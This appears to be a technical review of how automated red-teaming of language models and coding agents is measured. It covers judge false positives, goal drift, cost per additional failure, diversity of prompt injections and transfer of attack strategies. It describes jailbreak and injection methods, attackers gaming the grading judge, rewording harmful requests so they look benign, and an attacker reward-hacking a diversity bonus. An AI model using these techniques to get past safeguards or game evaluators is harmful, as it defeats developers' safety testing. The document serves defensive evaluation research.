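An attacker that needs only one success also needs only one mistake by the judge. Suppose that an attack never works, and that the judge wrongly accepts 2% of replies. The chance of at least one false success in ten independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The tester would report a success rate of about 18% for an attack that does nothing. The best-of-K formula gives this figure when the judge's errors are counted in place of real successes. A fixed suite scored by the same judge would show a success rate of 2%, so the attacker would appear 16 percentage points more successful.

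A judge that misreads one reply to a goal will probably misread similar replies, so false successes will cluster on fewer goals than the formula predicts. A tester can measure this effect by running the full number of attempts on goals where people have confirmed that every reply is harmless.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) shows how the problem can affect a real comparison. Its attacker gets three tries per goal, each a conversation of up to eight turns. The researchers estimate that their judge wrongly flags about 12% of harmless conversations. If these errors were independent, three tries would produce a false success on about 32% of failed goals. The true figure is probably lower, because the errors aren't independent and the 12% includes conversations flagged for only mild violations, while a success requires a severe one.

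The researchers estimate the resulting error in their success rates at only about 2.5 points. They argue that the results are more robust because successful attacks take four or five turns of conversation. But a run ends as soon as the judge gives one severe rating, so each extra turn gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. They also say that all the gaps they report are larger than the error, yet on several targets ATTCK-R beat X-Teaming, its strongest rival, by two points or less.

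Correcting for false successes can change which attack looks best. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with up to 10,000 attempts per prompt had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision on that attack. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

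RedCodeAgent stops at the first attempt judged successful and stores the run in its memory, so a false success can affect later attacks as well as add one case to the score. If the remote-control program was a false success, RedCodeAgent would have learned from it that such a program is good enough.

### When the same judge guides and grades

The calculation above treats the judge's mistakes as random. If the attacker sees the verdicts and adjusts its prompts in response, it may learn to elicit replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes. This can happen without any intent to fool the judge, because an attacker rewarded for a verdict will keep using whatever produces it.

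*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack, GCG-REINFORCE, that uses a judge's scores directly to improve its prompts. One of the tested judges did slightly worse than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones when GCG-REINFORCE was used on Llama-3.1-8B. The same judge did better on replies from ordinary GCG, which doesn't use a judge during the attack. Across several attacks, people didn't consistently rate the replies as more harmful as the search went on.

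Chouldechova's team found a smaller effect when they tested the method that collects many replies and picks one. Using the final judge to pick raised the success rate only modestly compared with using a separate scoring model. That scoring model had the same kind of training as the judge, though, and may have made the same mistakes. Picking from finished replies also gives an attacker less opportunity to exploit a judge than rewriting prompts over many rounds.

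RedCodeAgent's feedback comes from the same evaluation that decides its final score. This is less worrying on RedCode-Exec, where the attacker would have to find a loophole in a script, than on RedCode-Gen. DTap scores attacks by checking the environment because attackers can exploit a model judge. A separate model advises DTap's attacker after a failure but doesn't decide whether an attack succeeded.

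A second judge that plays no part in the attack can remove many false successes. In the example with ten attempts, the first judge accepts 18% of failed goals. If the second judge also has a 2% false-positive rate and makes its mistakes independently, it accepts only 2% of those, or about 0.4% of all failed goals. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 18%.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, reached the same conclusion after many of the successful jailbreaks reported by their own tests turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Using assumed error rates, they calculate what happens when 5% of attempts succeed and a simple pattern-matching judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge would accept 330, of which 45 would be real successes. Adding an independent second judge would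 raise the real share from 14% to 57%. They advise using a different provider's model or a different kind of evidence for the second judge, because the same model with a new prompt tends to repeat its errors.

### Goal drift

Goal drift occurs when a rewritten prompt no longer asks for the original harm. A judge can then classify the reply correctly and still report a false success. For example, an attacker might turn a request for ransomware into one for an ordinary file-encryption program. The target would help, and a keyword rule would record a success on the ransomware goal.

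RedCodeAgent instructs its attacker to keep to the original goal. On RedCode-Exec, a script also checks for the original outcome, so if the attacker deletes a different file instead, the attack fails. RMCBench's keyword rule doesn't check this, so on that suite the instructions are the main protection against drifting from the goal.

A reworded prompt can also request the same outcome without the signs that it is harmful. In one example from Guo's team, RedCodeAgent changed "dangerous alias" to "customized alias" (an alias is a shortcut that runs another command). The script can confirm that the target added the alias, so the target did fail in one sense. But it had less reason to refuse, and training it to refuse dangerous requests might not help. Checking what the command does before it runs would be more useful.

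Drift can also distort comparisons between attackers. ATTCK-R counts any severe policy violation as a success, so a conversation that moved from one harm to another might still count. RED QUEEN, a method it was compared with, apparently drew its harmful requests from its own dataset, which would mean the two methods had different goals.

Some attack goals are so mild that meeting them may not break the model provider's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from an earlier jailbreak comparison. They concluded that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

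One safeguard is to show the judge the original request instead of the attacker's version. The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw the original request, but they judged whether the target was willing to help, so malware that didn't run could still count as harmful. DTap's checks address both problems by testing whether a particular outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, has occurred. These checks take far more work than a keyword list because the team designed one by hand for each of its 3,876 attack tasks.

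## Cost, variety and transfer as tests of scale

A high attack success rate doesn't show that a method of red teaming scales, even if a strict judge confirms every success. Guo and colleagues call RedCodeAgent scalable because testers can keep adding attack tools to it, although its results levelled off after the first few. A more demanding definition is that a team can test many more goals and targets without a matching rise in cost and human work. Whether a method meets it depends on four things that a tester can measure:

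- How much does it cost to find each further failure?
- Are the failures distinct, or do most of them come from one weakness?
- Can a tester move the attacker to a new target without rebuilding it?
- Does the attacker keep finding failures as defences change?

### What each additional success costs

Guo's team timed several methods on the 810 RedCode-Exec cases against OpenCodeInterpreter. The original prompts took an average of 36 seconds per case, and RedCodeAgent took 121. Running the union of tools took 150 seconds when the script stopped at the first success and 337 when it ran every method.

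Dividing time by success rate gives 66 seconds per success for the original prompts and 167 for the agent. But this credits the agent with all the easy cases that the original prompts also solve. A developer who already has the fixed suite needs to know the price of the extra successes:

Cost per additional success = (*T*ₐ − *T*₀) / (*S*ₐ − *S*₀)

Here *T* is the average time per case and *S* is the success rate, with ₐ for the attacker and ₀ for the original prompts. For RedCodeAgent, this is

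(121.17 − 36.25) / (0.7247 − 0.5519) ≈ 490 seconds

and for the union it is

(150.25 − 36.25) / (0.6864 − 0.5519) ≈ 850 seconds

Over the whole suite, the agent found 140 more failures than the original prompts and took 19 hours longer. The script found 109 more and took about 26 hours longer.

The script's tools differ widely from one another, which its average doesn't show. The next table gives the time each step takes, calculated from the published times on the assumption that a tool takes as long on hard cases as on easy ones.

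| Tool, in the order the script ran them | Cases still unsolved | Seconds per case | New successes | Seconds per new success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 363 | 71 | 59 | 440 |
| AmpleGCG | 304 | 45 | 12 | 1,150 |
| AdvPrompter | 292 | 133 | 23 | 1,680 |
| AutoDAN | 269 | 52 | 15 | 930 |

A script that sends the original prompt and then a GCG version takes 440 seconds per additional failure, slightly less than the agent's 490. The agent is faster only after these quick successes run out. Its other 81 additional failures take about 530 seconds each, compared with about 1,330 each for the remaining 50 that the longer script found.

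AdvPrompter accounts for much of the script's time. Dropping it would lose at most 23 successes and reduce the script's overall time per additional success to 640 seconds or less. The comparison therefore depends on how carefully someone chose the script's tools, as well as on the agent's decisions.

These times exclude training the language models that AdvPrompter and AmpleGCG rely on, which took place before the experiment. This omission affects both the agent and the script, since both use these tools. The times do include RedCodeAgent's learning, because it builds its memory during the run.

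### Calls, hours and training

Zhou and colleagues measure cost in calls to language models. Against Llama-3.1-70B, AutoRedTeamer made 14 calls per test case, plus 82 to build its library of attacks. The library adds about a third of a call per case when spread over the 240 HarmBench prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo made 8 calls per case, after about 60,000 calls of preparation. It would have to run on about 10,000 test cases before its total fell below AutoRedTeamer's.

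The figure of 82 calls may be incomplete. AutoRedTeamer wrote eight new tools, so 82 calls is about ten per tool, which is few for both writing a tool and testing it on a set of prompts.

AutoRedTeamer makes fewer calls than PAIR but takes longer to run. Zhou's team reports a 46% reduction in computational cost, which matches the fall from PAIR's 26 calls per case to AutoRedTeamer's 14. The full test took 4 hours and 25 minutes with AutoRedTeamer and 1 hour and 36 minutes with PAIR. AutoRedTeamer's success rate was 82%, compared with 60% for PAIR, so it found about 53 more failures, with a little over three minutes of extra running time for each. Those additional failures may justify the longer run.

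RedEvoAgent's learned strategy also reduces the number of tool calls at test time. Over the 280 test cases from Agent Security Bench, with MiniMax-M2.5 as the target model in Claude Code, the average fell from 3.0 to 1.8 calls per case, or about 336 fewer calls in total, while the success rate rose.

The saving doesn't account for the work of learning the strategy. Zhang and colleagues used 560 attacks in total to measure the tools separately. Their procedure then called for three passes through the training cases and five through the validation cases, which adds 440 runs of the agent. That makes 1,000 attacks before the test began, plus the work of the stronger model that wrote the strategy. At 1.2 calls saved per case, the attacker would have to run on about 470 cases to recover the first 560 attacks alone.

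Besides saving calls, the strategy found about 44 more failures on the test cases. Using 1,000 training attacks to find 44 additional failures is a lot if the developer uses the strategy only once. The number of training attacks per additional failure falls if the same strategy works on later test cases or other targets.

### Whether the failures are distinct

An attacker with a higher success rate on the same goals hasn't necessarily found more weaknesses. Suppose Attacker A succeeds on 80 of 100 goals, always with the same trick. Attacker B succeeds on only 50 but gives the developer more information about the target, because it uses five unrelated tricks that each work on ten goals. If the developer fixes the weakness behind A's trick, all 80 of A's successes disappear. Fixing one of the weaknesses B found leaves 40 successes and four weaknesses to fix.

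Solved cases are rarely distinguished from distinct vulnerabilities in published counts. Guo and colleagues describe the 82 cases that only RedCodeAgent solved as "unique vulnerabilities". But RedCode-Exec has 30 similar cases in each scenario, so the 82 could come from as few as three scenarios.

Taking goals from a fixed suite also limits what RedCodeAgent can find. RedCode-Exec has no cases on SQL injection, in which text entered by a user changes the meaning of a database command, so Guo's team wrote 30. RedCodeAgent succeeded on 20 of them against OpenCodeInterpreter, compared with 15 for the unmodified prompts, and on 15 against the ReAct agent, compared with 6. RedCodeAgent worked in the new category without any changes, but people first had to identify the category and supply the goals.

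### One injection, thousands of copies

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that automated red teams may be collecting thousands of versions of a single attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the article, compared two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which don't choose among tools. Each is a language model that learns to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward whenever an injection works.

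Both attackers had 560 pairs to work on, each combining an innocent user's task with an attacker's goal. The targets were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues saved all successful injections and trained the target to resist them, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate correct behaviour. They then tested the hardened target on 40 pairs from a different suite, AgentDojo, using three attacks not used in training.

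The table also includes the team's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. The rates after hardening are for whichever of the three new attacks worked best.

| Target | Measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Practice pairs broken | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Successful injections saved | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B | Attack success after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
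| Qwen3-4B | Attack success after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Practice pairs broken | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Successful injections saved | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke more practice pairs than RL-Hammer and saved more injections, but its collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The only large difference was with Qwen3-4B and reinforcement learning, where the new attacks broke 19 of the 40 pairs after training on PISmith's collection and 11 after training on RL-Hammer's, a gap of about 1.9 standard errors. The other three comparisons differed by only one or two pairs. The study is therefore good evidence that a bigger collection needn't produce a better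 defence, though only weak evidence that it produces a worse one.

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers found a few techniques that worked and then kept rewording them. To test this, they had a language model describe how each injection worked and condensed the descriptions into 32 basic techniques. Another model then rated how well these techniques explained a separate set of attacks, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two of nine stages.

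The falling score suggests a problem with the measure. A collection that only grows can't lose a technique, so the fall must come from how the method summarises the collection. He's team suggests that frequently repeated techniques may crowd out the others. The team hasn't checked the rating model against human judgments. It also didn't count how many injections used each technique, so the "thousands" of copies are an inference. It doesn't claim that low variety is the only cause of the weak defences.

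PIPETTE-Red gets an extra reward for variety:

Extra reward = success × (1 − share explained by known techniques)

Success is scored as 1 or 0. For a successful injection, the extra reward ranges from near 0 when known techniques explain it almost completely to near 1 when they barely explain it. A failed injection gets no reward, so the attacker can't gain by writing unusual nonsense.

PIPETTE-Red broke the most practice pairs on both models, and its collections produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons. At least here, looking for variety didn't mean accepting fewer successes. However, PIPETTE-Red worked on 12 pairs at each training step, while the other attackers worked on four. Over 250 steps, that gave it 3,000 chances to attack a pair, compared with 1,000 for each of the others. The additional chances could have raised its success rate and made its collection more varied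 even without the extra reward.

Tool-selecting attackers are partly protected from this problem because tools such as obfuscation and code substitution produce very different attacks. But learning can narrow their choices, because RedCodeAgent's memory and RedEvoAgent's strategy both favour what has already worked. Neither rewards the attacker for finding a new weakness.

### Variety on an embedding map

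Zhou and colleagues tried to measure variety. They took successful test cases from three randomly chosen mid-level risk categories and used an embedding model to plot them by similarity of meaning. AutoRedTeamer's cases covered a wider area than PAIR's and lay closer to AIR-Bench's human-edited prompts. They concluded from this that AutoRedTeamer matches the diversity of human-curated suites.

The comparison covers only three of more than 40 categories and relies on a visual reading of a plot rather than a numerical score. The plot also includes only successful cases. AIR-Bench's prompts succeed much less often than AutoRedTeamer's on some targets, so the plot may omit more of AIR-Bench's variety than of AutoRedTeamer's.

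A more basic limitation is that an embedding reflects a text's topic and style. A prompt about banking and one about medicine can be far apart on the map yet exploit the same weakness. AutoRedTeamer has tools that move a request into a historical setting or rewrite it in an uncommon dialect, and these would place prompts farther apart on the map whether or not they exposed different weaknesses.

Such measures can be misleading. He and colleagues report that when they rewarded RL-Hammer for differences in wording or embedding, the attacker earned the reward by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. AutoRedTeamer received no reward for spreading its points out, so it had less incentive to do this. But a developer still can't tell from the plot how many separate repairs the target needs.

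A better test for that purpose is to harden the target by training it on a collection of attacks and then attack it with something new, as He's team did. If the collection covers many weaknesses, the training should also protect the target against attacks that the collection doesn't contain.

### Moving a learned strategy to a new target

Zhang's team tested whether RedEvoAgent's strategy would work outside the setting where the attacker had learned it. They applied the strategy learned for MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code to the same model in Codex, without further learning. In separate tests, they kept Claude Code and gave the strategy to two smaller attacker models in place of GPT-4o mini.

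| What changed | Success without a strategy | Success with the transferred strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Harness: Claude Code to Codex | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| Attacker: GPT-4o mini to Qwen3-8B | 89.7% | 95.3% |
| Attacker: GPT-4o mini to Qwen3-4B | 83.3% | 90.6% |

A strategy learned directly on Codex reached 92.8%. The transferred strategy achieved about four-fifths of the gain from direct learning, without another 1,000 training attacks. This is the best evidence so far that training on one target can be reused for another.

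The transfer from Claude Code to Codex was fairly easy, though, because the target model, test cases and toolbox stayed the same. FlipAttack was the strongest single tool in both harnesses, so a strategy that ranked it first in Claude Code would still have been right in Codex. A harder test would use a different target model on which the best tool from the first setting works badly. The attacker would then have to notice that its earlier strategy no longer worked.

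Without any strategy, Qwen3-8B succeeded as the attacker on 89.7% of cases, while GPT-4o mini succeeded on 77.5%. Changing the attacker model raised the success rate by 12 points, not much less than the 16 points that GPT-4o mini gained from its learned strategy. A developer might do well to try a few attacker models before paying for any training.

### Keeping up with attacks and defences

A toolbox goes out of date as developers train their models to resist known attacks. AutoRedTeamer is designed to renew its own toolbox. It searches the academic database Semantic Scholar for papers on jailbreaking from the past year and scores each for novelty, difference from the existing tools and reported results. It then drafts proposals for new tools from the highest-scoring papers, sometimes combining ideas from several. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the code.

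A new tool joins the library only if it succeeds on at least 30% of a small set of HarmBench prompts. Three of the tools added this way succeeded on 48%, 42% and 31% of prompts when Zhou's team later tested them separately on Llama-3.1-70B. The human-supplied ArtPrompt scored 40%.

The 30% threshold keeps out broken tools, but it doesn't measure whether a new tool adds anything. A tool that succeeds on 40% of prompts passes even if the library already succeeds on all of them, while one that succeeds on 20% fails even if no other tool works on those prompts. The threshold would also be far too strict on a well-defended target such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against which even the complete AutoRedTeamer system succeeded on only 28% of prompts. A better rule would admit a tool if it succeeded on enough of the prompts where the current library fails.

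Zhou and colleagues call this process lifelong, but they built the library once and then tested it. To find out whether it keeps up, they would have to repeat the search at intervals and test each version of the library on newly released models. A system that learns from published papers will tend to lag, since developers can read the same papers and train against the attacks in them.

Zhou's team tested how well these attackers performed on Llama-3.1-70B with three published defences from 2023 and 2024. The strongest, RPO, which adds text optimised to keep the model safe, reduced AutoRedTeamer's success rate from 82% to 39% and PAIR's from 60% to 7%. A defence that shows the model examples of refusals reduced the two rates to 54% and 36%. AutoRedTeamer retained a larger share of its success in each case, which supports the argument for having several kinds of attack available.

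Guo and colleagues added two safety filters, LlamaFirewall and LlamaGuard, to the RedCode-Exec experiment. RedCodeAgent's success rate stayed at 72.47% with the first and fell to 71.11% with the second. But the filters also lowered the success rate of the unmodified prompts by only about 2 points, so these results don't show that the agent can adapt to a defence.

Targets trained to resist injections are a harder test. A search that tried up to 248 injections per pair broke 92.5% of the 40 selected pairs on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. After He's team hardened the model with the complete PIPETTE method, the same search broke 10%. The team ran only one round of attack and defence, and warns that this can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. It also suspects that an attacker starting a second round might succeed too rarely to learn from its successes.

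### The case for keeping fixed suites

Fixed suites are still useful for regression testing, which needs a test that stays the same. If an adaptive attacker's success rate rises from 60% to 70%, the target may have become weaker, or the attacker may have improved. RedCodeAgent's success rate differed by 14 percentage points between two attacker models tested on the same target.

A fixed suite also doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. A low score from an adaptive attacker may mean that the target is secure or that the attacker is weak, and an organisation without much expertise may be unable to tell which. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people can now red-team leading models because the models are more robust and attacks on agents take more technical work to set up. His company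 sells red-teaming services, so he has an interest in saying this, but his claim is consistent with the falling success rates on hardened targets.

Fixed attacks need fewer runs than adaptive searches, so they can be tested on more cases. He et al. sent fixed attacks to 420 pairs from AgentDojo. Running their two adaptive searches on all 420 could have taken up to 209,160 runs for each defence, so they used only 40 pairs, and each success changed the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. They used the same 40 pairs for every target and defence, because even a comparison of adaptive attacks needs some fixed goals.

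A fixed suite can nevertheless give false reassurance. The same study tested SecOPD, an earlier method of training a model to ignore injections, on Qwen3.6-27B. Five kinds of fixed attack succeeded on an average of 0.5% of the AgentDojo pairs, while an adaptive search broke 30% of the 40 selected pairs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the selected pairs were probably easier to break and the search had up to 248 attempts at each. But a developer who saw only the fixed-attack results would have had little reason to look for more weaknesses.

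One reply is that testers can have both by saving successful adaptive attacks as new fixed suites, as DTap's researchers did. RedCodeAgent's saved prompts also worked better than the originals on Cursor and Codeium. In the AIR-Bench experiment, Zhou's team left out tools that encode the text so that other testers could use AutoRedTeamer's final prompts as starting points. Another way to renew tests is to keep adding attack scenarios. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest, with $300,000 in prizes, released new ones every week.

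Building a fixed suite from attacks that succeeded once introduces selection bias. Suppose an attacker tries 100 prompts, each with a 30% chance of working. About 30 succeed and go into the suite. When the tester reruns the suite on the same target, only about nine work. The success rate appears to have fallen from 100% to 30%, although the target hasn't changed. The tester should therefore run the saved attacks several times on the original target and use that result as the baseline.

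The developer should also group the saved cases by technique and report a score for each group. Otherwise, if most cases rely on one technique, a single repair could make the target look almost completely secure. Separate scores would also show which weaknesses remain. To compare this year's product with last year's, the developer should keep the old suite unchanged alongside the new one. Some cases should also stay out of training, so that the score still indicates how the target would handle an attack it hasn't seen.
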